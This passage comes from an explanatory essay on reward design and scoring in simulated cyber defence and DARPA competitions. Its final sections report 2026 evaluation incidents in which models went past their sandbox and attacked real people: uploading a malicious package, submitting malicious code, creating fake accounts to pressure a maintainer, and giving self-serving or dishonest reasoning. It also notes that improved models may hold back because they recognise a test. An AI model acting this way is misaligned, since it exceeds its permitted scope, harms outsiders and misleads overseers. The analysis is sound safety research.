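*R* = −0.1 × (*H* − 1) − *S* − *B* − 10 × *I*

where *H* is the number of hosts under the red agent's full control, *S* is the number of servers under its full control, *B* is 1 if the blue agent restores a machine, and *I* is 1 if the red agent disrupts the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from *H* because the blue agent can do nothing about the first host. Every term is a loss, so the best possible total is zero. The blue agent gets it only if the attacker never takes another machine and the blue agent never restores one.

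These numbers settle how much security is worth an interruption of service. Suppose the attacker controls a machine with probability *p*, and restoring the machine would keep the attacker off it for *n* steps. Restoring costs 1. It saves an expected 0.1*pn* on a user host and *pn* on a server, so the rule for isolating a host, *p* > *C*/*B*, becomes *p* > 10/*n* for a user host and *p* > 1/*n* for a server:

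| Steps of protection | Restore a user host if *p* is above | Restore a server if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | never | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A good policy would restore somewhat sooner than this, because the attacker can use one machine to reach others. But the formula alone sets the trade-off between interrupting a machine and leaving it compromised. For an owner who thought an interruption five times as bad, every threshold would be five times as high.

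Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, list several equivalences in the CAGE 2 reward that are hard to justify. Losing control of the operational server carries the same penalty as losing any other server, although the attacker is then much closer to causing the disruption that carries a penalty of 10. Restoring a user host carries the same penalty as leaving it compromised for ten steps, which discourages the defender from cleaning the machines that the attacker must pass through first. Other simulators use different relative penalties. In Yawning Titan, the penalty for isolating a machine is ten times the penalty for restoring it, and Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for the figures.

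Very different runs can also produce the same total score. The top entry in Kiely and colleagues' results lost about 14 points over 100 steps against the attacker that goes directly for the operational server. A defender could lose 14 points by restoring fourteen machines and never losing a server, or by restoring four and letting the attacker disrupt the factory once. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the events in each run, as Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did for two of the entries in Kiely's results, in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*.

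### Simpler rewards

Bates and colleagues tested whether training needs such a detailed reward. Using a corrected version of CAGE 2, they compared the standard reward with three sparse ones, which respond to only a few situations. The first gives a point for every step on which no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet. The second deducts a point whenever the attacker disrupts the operational server, and the third combines the two.

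To compare agents trained on different rewards, they needed a measure that didn't depend on any of them. They counted compromised machines, and took the highest number reached at any moment in a step. If the attacker controls three machines and the defender then cleans one before the step ends, the count is 3, whereas a reward calculated at the end of the step would register only 2. They trained 25 agents on each reward and tested them over 1,000 rounds of 100 steps, against the attacker that goes directly for the operational server:

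| Reward in training | Compromised machines per step | Same, worst 5% | Machines restored per round | Disruptions per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point for a safe network | 1.29 | 3.11 | 66 | 0.28 |
| Deduction for disruption | 2.77 | 3.64 | 29 | 4.93 |
| Both | 1.35 | 2.93 | 75 | 2.56 |
| Standard CAGE 2 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 86 | 0.03 |

Awarding a point for a safe network gave the lowest average count, and those agents mostly kept the attacker among the user hosts. Agents trained on the standard reward let the attacker gain full control of enterprise machines about 22 times a round and spent most of their effort restoring them. Bates and colleagues suggest that this may even be the best way to maximise the standard reward, since it keeps the attacker stuck close to the target, but they consider it untenable on a real network. The deduction for disruption performed worst. A defender learns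 less from such a reward as it improves, because the disasters that trigger the deduction become rare.

Whether the sparse reward is better depends on what the network's owner wants. Counting compromised machines treats them all alike, which suits a reward for having none compromised. An owner who mainly fears a halt in production would prefer the standard reward, because agents trained with it allowed about a tenth as many disruptions and did better in the worst 5% of cases.

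The agents were also far from maximising their reward. Those trained on the standard reward scored −0.99 per step on it, or about −99 a round, and about 86 of those points were penalties for restoring machines. The best competition entries had lost only about 11 points a round against the same attacker in the original simulator. Bates and colleagues used default training settings without tuning them, so their experiment compares what agents learn from each reward under ordinary training. The best possible policies for the four rewards might compare quite differently.

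The results in Yawning Titan make the difference between a reward and what an agent learns from it especially clear. In a network of 50 machines where the attacker always moved first, all 25 agents that received a point for a safe network found the best policy. None of the 25 that lost a point for each compromised machine found it, although the same policy would have maximised both rewards.

That behaviour was restoring a machine at every step. Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards can lead agents to use costly actions sparingly even without a penalty for them. This is true of their CAGE 2 agents, which restored 66 machines a round instead of 86. But in this part of the Yawning Titan experiment, the two sparse rewards that include a point for a safe network led to more restoring than any other reward. If the owner cares about availability, it is risky to leave it out of the reward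 and hope the agent shows restraint.

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, also recommend simple rewards, though Hicks and Bates co-wrote both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first. The paper reports on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments. More generally, it advises designers to justify each reward by the operational aim behind it and document the reasoning, to reduce the risk of reward hacking. For example, a reward that ignores compromises undone within a step gives the defender no reason to prevent them. The paper also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. It recommends that researchers report which machines the attacker reached and how often, along with the average reward.

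### Rewards from a language model

Choosing these numbers is hard work for specialists, so Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, gave the job to an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4. Their simulated network had 15 hosts, and the blue agent could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. They gave the LLM the specialists' rewards and asked it to make the defender more "proactive". Its first version paid the defender for placing decoys. They then refined the request, and its second version charged for decoys again, but much less than the specialists had:

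| Blue agent's action | Specialists' reward | First LLM version | Second LLM version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a decoy | −20 | +20 | −5 |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −5 | −5 |

These are the immediate rewards; the LLM's versions also included smaller recurring ones. Penalties for the attacker's successes, and bonuses when it attacked a decoy, came on top. Mukherjee and colleagues had the LLM rewrite the scoring of the attacker's actions too, once for an "aggressive" attacker and once for a "stealthy" one. They trained a defender for each of the nine combinations and recorded how many steps the attacker needed to do damage for the first time. The figures below are the number of steps that it exceeded in 95% of rounds, so higher is better for the defender:

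| Scoring of the attacker | Specialists' reward | First LLM version | Second LLM version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The first LLM version of the reward function was never the best. It rewards the defender for its actions rather than for the state of the network, which Russell and Norvig advise against. A defender could gain 10 points by placing a decoy and immediately removing it, like the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and sucks it up again, though Mukherjee and colleagues do not report that any defender did this.

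The second version did better in two rows out of three, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a defender should switch to it when it meets a stealthy or aggressive attacker. But the attacker behaved the same way in all nine combinations and only the defender's penalties for the attacker's actions changed, so the experiment doesn't support that advice. Each figure also comes from 50 rounds, so it depends on the two or three in which the attacker was fastest. The study does show that an LLM can write rewards that train a working defender, and that its first attempt can contain an obvious flaw.

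### Changing a trained defender's priorities

A trained neural network has no utility value that its owner can edit, as a utility-based agent does, so changing its priorities normally means writing a new reward and retraining it. Mujtaba and colleagues tried to avoid this by adjusting the defender's choices while it runs.

They added three servers to CAGE 2, which handle logins, a database and a website, and deliberately left them out of the reward. A defender trained on that reward ignored them, as one would expect when an objective omits something. The researchers then wrote a second policy that favours whichever actions best protect a chosen priority: confidentiality, integrity or availability. At each step the defender draws its action from a mixture of the two,

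π(*a*) = (1 − α) × π₁(*a*) + α × π₂(*a*)

where π₁ is the trained policy, π₂ is the one for the new priority, and an operator sets α between 0 and 1. If the trained policy would restore the database server with probability 0.1 and the new one with probability 0.7, setting α to 0.5 makes the probability 0.4. In an adaptive version, α is 0 until the defender observes damage to a server that matters to the priority, and 1 while the damage lasts.

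The results for confidentiality, against an attacker that targets the three new servers, were:

| Defender | Damage to the new servers | Original reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only monitors the network | 0.61 | −3,199 |
| Trained policy alone (α = 0) | 0.61 | −588 |
| Equal mixture (α = 0.5) | 0.29 | −991 |
| New policy alone (α = 1) | 0.27 | −3,648 |
| Adaptive | 0.28 | −970 |
| Retrained with a bonus for confidentiality | 0.27 | −723 |

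The mixture and the adaptive version halved the damage without retraining, but they scored substantially lower on the original reward. Following the new policy alone was worse for the rest of the network than watching and doing nothing.

Retraining gave a better result on both measures, which may be because maximising a combined objective differs from mixing policies. Suppose one action scores 10 on the original reward and 0 on the new priority, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 8 on each. If each policy always picks the action that scores highest on its own measure, an equal mixture averages 5 on each measure and never includes the third action. An agent that maximised the sum of the two scores would choose the third action every time.

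Retraining became unreliable in larger networks. With 46 hosts and availability as the priority, the retrained defender hardly protected the new servers, and damage was 0.48, compared with 0.08 for the adaptive defender. But the adaptive defender scored about −11,200 on the original reward, again worse than the −8,300 of a defender that only watched.

Mujtaba and colleagues also report an "alignment score", the share of steps on which the defender chose an action that suits the priority. It stays near 1.00 for the new policy at every network size, but the policy is designed to choose such actions, so damage is a better guide to whether the method works. With 46 hosts and integrity as the priority, the new policy scored 1.00, but damage was 0.59, the same as under the original policy. The damage figure gives confidentiality most of the weight, which probably explains part of the lack of improvement.

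### An attacker who adapts

All these defenders trained against attackers that follow a script. A real attacker can observe a defence and change plans, which causes a problem for defining rationality as expected-utility maximisation. Calculating expected utility requires the probability of each outcome given the defender's action. There is no fixed probability if the outcome depends on what the attacker does and the attacker's choice depends on what it expects the defender to do.

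In an invented example, a defender can guard only one of two servers. A successful attack on server A causes a loss of 100, and one on server B a loss of 50. A guarded server is safe. Past attackers chose A 80% of the time and B the other 20%. Guarding A has an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10, and guarding B has an expected loss of 0.8 × 100 = 80, so the defender guards A. An attacker who notices this will always attack B, which raises the expected loss from 10 to 50.

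Suppose the defender instead guards A at random two-thirds of the time. An attack on A then causes an expected loss of 100 × 1/3, or about 33, and an attack on B causes an expected loss of 50 × 2/3, also about 33, so the attacker can't do better by switching targets. If the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, the attacker's matching strategy is to attack A one-third of the time. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

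The equilibrium strategy limits the loss to 33 against any attacker, but it loses 23 more than necessary against the attacker who never adapts. Expected-utility maximisation doesn't single it out. Against an attacker who chooses A one-third of the time, guarding A, guarding B and any mixture of the two have the same expected loss, so all are rational by Russell and Norvig's definition. The reason to mix is that the attacker could exploit any other choice.

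Several of the best CAGE 2 entries exploited the fixed set of scripted attackers by using a separate policy for each one and a selector that identified which one they were facing. This is rational for an agent that knows the list of possible opponents, but it offers no protection against an attacker that isn't on the list.

Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025), in *CyGym*, built a simulator that looks for equilibria instead. Each side has its own utility function, which adds up over the whole game:

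- Attacker: value of the compromised devices − cost of its actions
- Defender: value of the work completed − value of the compromised devices − cost of its actions

When the two sides' rewards are added together, the value of compromised devices cancels, but the work and the costs do not. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and both sides can lose from the same event. In the main experiment, one unit of completed work and one device compromised for one step were each worth 1.

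The method for finding an equilibrium starts with a few strategies for each side and works out the equilibrium among those. Reinforcement learning then searches for a better reply for each side, adds it to the list, and the process repeats. The result is approximate, because the search finds better replies and not necessarily the best ones. Against the equilibrium attacker, three defences had these average payoffs:

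| Defence | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 1,328 | −15 |
| None | 1,274 | −38 |
| Scan every 7 days, full reset every 30 | 840 | −442 |

The fixed schedule limited the attacker's gains the most, but it was by far the worst for the defender, presumably because the resets destroyed so much work. The attacker gained slightly more against the equilibrium defender than against no defence at all, but the equilibrium defender's choice was still right by its own utility function. When Lanier and Vorobeychik raised the value of work, the defender scanned less often, and when they made the penalty for defending large enough, it stopped defending. Whether a real owner should accept this depends on whether the value assigned to a compromised device covers everything the owner could lose, including through harm to customers.

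The simulation also shows that an equilibrium strategy may not maximise reward against a known opponent. Against the fixed schedule, an attacker that chose its moves at random earned about 1,044, compared with 840 for the equilibrium attacker. The equilibrium strategy suits an opponent who plays well, but it can miss gains against one who doesn't.

### From scores to real networks

The effect of using a fixed attacker is clearer in CAGE 4, a later challenge in which a team of blue agents defends a larger network and also loses points for work that simulated users can't complete. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, retested the two published defenders that other researchers use for comparison. When they replaced the standard attacker with one that concentrates on disrupting services, the average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points for one defender and from 136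 to 843 for the other. The second defender still lost fewer points, but the size of the loss depended mostly on the attacker.

Small differences in score may be due to chance. Two runs of the same policy on the same set of simulated situations could differ by up to 14.9 points because the policy chooses partly at random, while only 4.65 points separate the top two places on the challenge's leaderboard. The trade-off between security and availability also appears in a penalty that the published reward tables do not list. CAGE 4 deducts a point for every attempt to restore a machine, including attempts that the simulator discards because the agent is still busy. This penalty accounts for 41% of the first defender's losses and about 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders. An owner who could restore machines with little trouble would have much less reason to prefer the second defender.

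Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. One is the difference between the simulated network and a real one, including its users and attackers. The other comes from turning the defence problem into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. For instance, some simulators show the defender directly that a machine is compromised, which no real sensor can do reliably.

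Taking turns is another simplification of the second kind, and Bates and colleagues measured its effect in Yawning Titan. When the order of moves was random instead of attacker first, the average number of compromised machines rose from 0.9 to 4.5 for agents trained on the best sparse reward, and from about 6 to 13 for those trained on the most detailed reward. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, also found bugs in the original CAGE 2 software that probably influenced the strategies agents learned, including one that made it treat one type of decoy as another.

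Simulator scores are therefore reasonable evidence of which of two defenders does better under the same rules, if the difference is large and holds against several attackers. They are poor evidence of how much a defender would save a real organisation, because the attacker, the timing and the harm from an interruption would all be different. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 report from a British defence programme that had some success in moving an agent from a simulator to a real system, after a great deal of engineering. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning, so nobody can yet check simulator rankings against losses on a live network.

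## Scores and purposes in cyber competitions and tests

Competitions publish their scoring rules in advance, so several teams build machines for the same explicit performance measure. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two competitions for programs that find and repair software flaws without human help.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Seven systems competed in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* calls the world's first all-computer "capture the flag" tournament. Each system ran its own copies of programs that contained deliberate flaws. Over 96 rounds, it could replace a program with a repaired version and earn points by proving that a rival's copy had a flaw.

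Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring rules they designed. In each round, a system's score for each program was

availability × security × evaluation

- *Availability* ran from 0 to 1. It fell if the program failed tests of its normal functions or needed over 5% more time or memory than the original.
- *Security* was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in the system's copy that round, and 1 if any did.
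- *Evaluation* was 1 plus the fraction of rivals in whose copies the system proved a flaw.

The formula includes availability because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. The designers multiplied the terms so that a system couldn't win by excelling at only one of them. They also scored results and let competitors choose their methods, much as Russell and Norvig advise.

An earlier qualifying event used the same structure, but its security term was zero unless the system blocked at least one of the organisers' own attacks. Price and colleagues list what four kinds of behaviour would earn, assuming that any repair is perfect:

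| What the system does | Qualifying event | Final, against one idle rival |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program and proves a flaw | 4 | 4 |
| Only repairs the program | 2 | 2 |
| Only proves a flaw | 0 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 2 |

Doing nothing was worthless in the qualifying event, but in the final it scored as well as a perfect repair if nobody attacked.

In fact it scored slightly better, because the final also penalised repairs. A program had zero availability in the round in which its team replaced it, to imitate the harm done by downtime, and rivals could study the replacement in the meantime. If a system proves no flaws itself and rivals successfully attack one of its programs in each of ten rounds, that program earns 10 points unrepaired and 18 with a perfect repair in the first round. If nobody attacks, the unrepaired program earns 20 and the repaired one still earns 18. The right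 time to deploy a repair therefore depended on what the other systems would do.

The designers expected teams to shift a lot of their defensive work to network filters, which screen the traffic reaching a program, but most teams used none. Interviews after the event suggested that some teams were not confident they could estimate how much a filter would slow the program, and feared a heavy penalty for slowing it. One team exploited the same penalty by using its proofs of flaws to slow its rivals' programs, lowering their availability scores.

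Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge. It received $2 million, ahead of Xandra ($1 million) and Mechaphish ($750,000), according to Linux Today's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem*. DARPA also invited Mayhem to play in the human tournament at the DEF CON hacking conference, a first for a machine (DARPA, 2016).

### The AI Cyber Challenge

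DARPA's second competition, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), ran from 2023 to 2025. As *SoK* (2026) describes it, teams built systems that use LLMs to find and repair flaws in real projects written in C and Java. The scoring guide for the final, from AIxCC (2025), awarded:

- 2 points for proving a flaw with an input that reliably crashes the program
- 6 points for a repair that removes a flaw and passes every test of the program's functions
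- 1 point for correctly judging whether a circulated report of a flaw was accurate
- a bonus for correctly matching proofs, repairs and reports that concern the same flaw, with an equal deduction for a wrong match

The first three awards shrank steadily to half their value by the deadline, so a repair was worth 6 points at the start, 4.5 halfway through and 3 at the end. The organisers then multiplied the total for each project by

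1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the fraction of the system's submissions that were accurate. This was lenient towards occasional errors. A system that was right half the time kept 94% of its points, but one that was right a tenth of the time kept only 34%. DARPA (2023) had explained that the multiplier was there to penalise systems for "spamming guesses".

Suppose a system submits a valid proof and a valid repair halfway through. The proof earns 1.5 points and the repair earns 4.5, and correctly matching them earns another 3, for a total of 9 before the accuracy multiplier. If the system claims that they match but they concern different flaws, it loses 3 points instead, for a total of 3.

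The two competitions had much the same purpose but gave competitors different reasons to hurry or wait. In 2016 deploying a repair took a service offline for a round, whereas in 2025 delay and inaccuracy reduced the score and downtime did not affect it. The AIxCC rules on repairs also changed during the competition. *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), by Trail of Bits, which later reached the final, describes draft rules that gave points for a repair accompanying a proof. The final rules let a system submit a repair for a flaw it had not proved.

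The organisers admitted that they could not rule out loopholes in the formula. They therefore banned teams from exploiting it without fixing anything and from making repairs that merely hid a flaw, and said they would audit submissions. The performance measure thus included the auditors' judgement as well as the formula, and a team could not simply program that judgement into its system.

Team Atlanta won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), as Friedman (2025) reported in *DARPA, health officials emphasize magnitude of AI Cyber Challenge*. The top three teams shared $8.5 million, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. The organisers also recognised qualities that the score left out. In the AIxCC results slides, for example, they credited Theori with spending the least money per repaired flaw.

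### Tests that reached real systems

AI developers and governments use similar exercises to measure how well new models can hack. The model has to retrieve secret data, the "flag", from a simulated network. In 2026 several models went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and companies.

Anthropic disclosed three such cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also examined the first three in depth. In all four, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

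The models Anthropic examined in depth described their surroundings differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and later accessed a real company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it.
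- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When it eventually realised its mistake, it stopped.

The fifth case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent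 solution. According to Cyber Daily, AISI blamed this error for pushing the models towards more transgressive ideas.

At first, investigators were charitable or cautious about what the models believed. In July, Anthropic treated its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models apparently believed the real targets they attacked were simulated. In August, AISI was not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

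Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now blamed recklessness in pursuing the task and reasoning biased towards whatever justified continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. Its verdict on the AISI case was harsher about honesty. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarises that verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty.

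### Replaying the incidents

Both organisations restarted the models partway through the recorded runs, with altered information and simulated responses from the outside world. This let them test whether a model's stated beliefs affected its actions.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the full report on AISI's investigation, edited the summary that the model relies on when its earlier work no longer fits in its memory. They added up to 16 notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the attack. With about four notes, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test, but its attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 notes, it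 continued to prepare or attempt an attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

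In Anthropic's replays of its own Mythos 5 incident, signs that the internet was real made the model much more likely to write that it was, but did not significantly change its actions. A plain statement that a particular host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder to use only the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

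Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar bias in the AISI case. When Mythos 5 was asked whether the maintainer was real, its answers often included the argument that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed the project was bait, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

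### False belief, missing cost or no stable utility

Neither organisation analyses these incidents in terms of expected utility, so the following interpretation goes beyond their findings. Suppose a model is choosing between attacking a possible outsider and giving up, which has a utility of 0. Let *G* be the expected gain from the attack in progress towards the flag, *q* the probability the model gives to the target being a real outsider, and *H* the disutility it assigns to harming one. An expected-utility maximiser attacks when

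*G* > *qH*

A maximiser could therefore attack a real person because its belief *q* is wrongly low, or because *H* is zero or too small. The second would be an example of Russell's complaint about objectives that omit something people value. If no fixed *H*, combined with a *q* that responds reasonably to the evidence, fits the model's conduct, then the model was not maximising a stable utility function over these outcomes.

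A false belief explains Opus 4.7's behaviour fairly well, though the model was mistaken about whether the attack was permitted rather than whether the situation was real. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked significantly less often. But the belief does not fully excuse the model, because it hardly ever checked whether it had permission. An easy check would have been worthwhile for a maximiser with a substantial *H*.

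If *H* is zero, a check has no value as a way to avoid harm. In Anthropic's incident, which lasted nearly 1,900 actions, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. This is some evidence that it gave little weight to outsiders. The internal research model did run such tests, but even a model whose only goal was the flag might run them to check that it was looking in the right place.

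The AISI replay is strong evidence against explaining Mythos 5's conduct by a simple false belief. The answers show that it could infer from the notes that the attack would harm a real person, yet this inference did not change its conduct. But the replay does not refute maximisation. A maximiser with a low *H* loses no utility by admitting that an attack would do harm, so it could give that answer and attack anyway. Other results from Järviniemi and colleagues also fit a low *H*. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5's mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

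A low *H* is a less convincing explanation of why the model ever stopped. The notes about the maintainer did not stop it, but adding a direct prohibition usually did, so it responded much more to being told not to attack than to the reasons for not attacking. A separate utility for obeying instructions could explain this, but then the reminder about scope should have worked as well after three turns as it did immediately, unless those turns had produced some reason to ignore it. Nothing about the permitted systems had changed, and the reminder was still in the model's context. The internal research model is a similar case, because it stopped when it realised that its target was real but carried on in most replays.

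The biased reasoning is a problem for both versions of the maximiser. In the expected-utility formula, probabilities depend on the evidence, not on what the agent wants to be true. If *q* falls whenever a high value would forbid the next step, the inequality no longer explains the attack, because the decision to attack helps determine *q*. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. Anthropic could not identify a single cause. It found examples of biased reasoning in training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence that training did not directly reward them.

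The evidence seems to fit a strong tendency to continue the current task better than it fits any stable utility function over flags and harm. Concern for outsiders had some influence, which varied with how explicit and recent the warning was. This is not proof, because a utility function that depends on the whole history could also fit this behaviour. The replays also started after the model had chosen its course, and their outside world was simulated, so a model would have been right to suspect that it was.

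Whether or not the models were maximising anything, the same action can count as rational by this definition under one measure and not under another. If capturing the flag is all that counts and no legitimate route exists, even a slim chance of success makes attacking an outsider better than giving up. If the measure includes harm to outsiders, the same attack is a bad choice. AISI's task listed what was out of scope, but such a list could not name every uninvolved person, and according to Axios, the models had no instruction to avoid the internet. AIxCC, by contrast, both restricted its systems' internet access and wrote down what would disqualify a team.

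In the 100 scenarios, OpenAI's newer models tried to deliver malicious code more often than its older ones. The rate was zero for GPT-5.5, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra usually stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But they also recognised far more often that the scenario might be a test of alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement comes from that. A maximiser that expects to be graded on whether it holds back has a reason to do so even if its *H* is zero.
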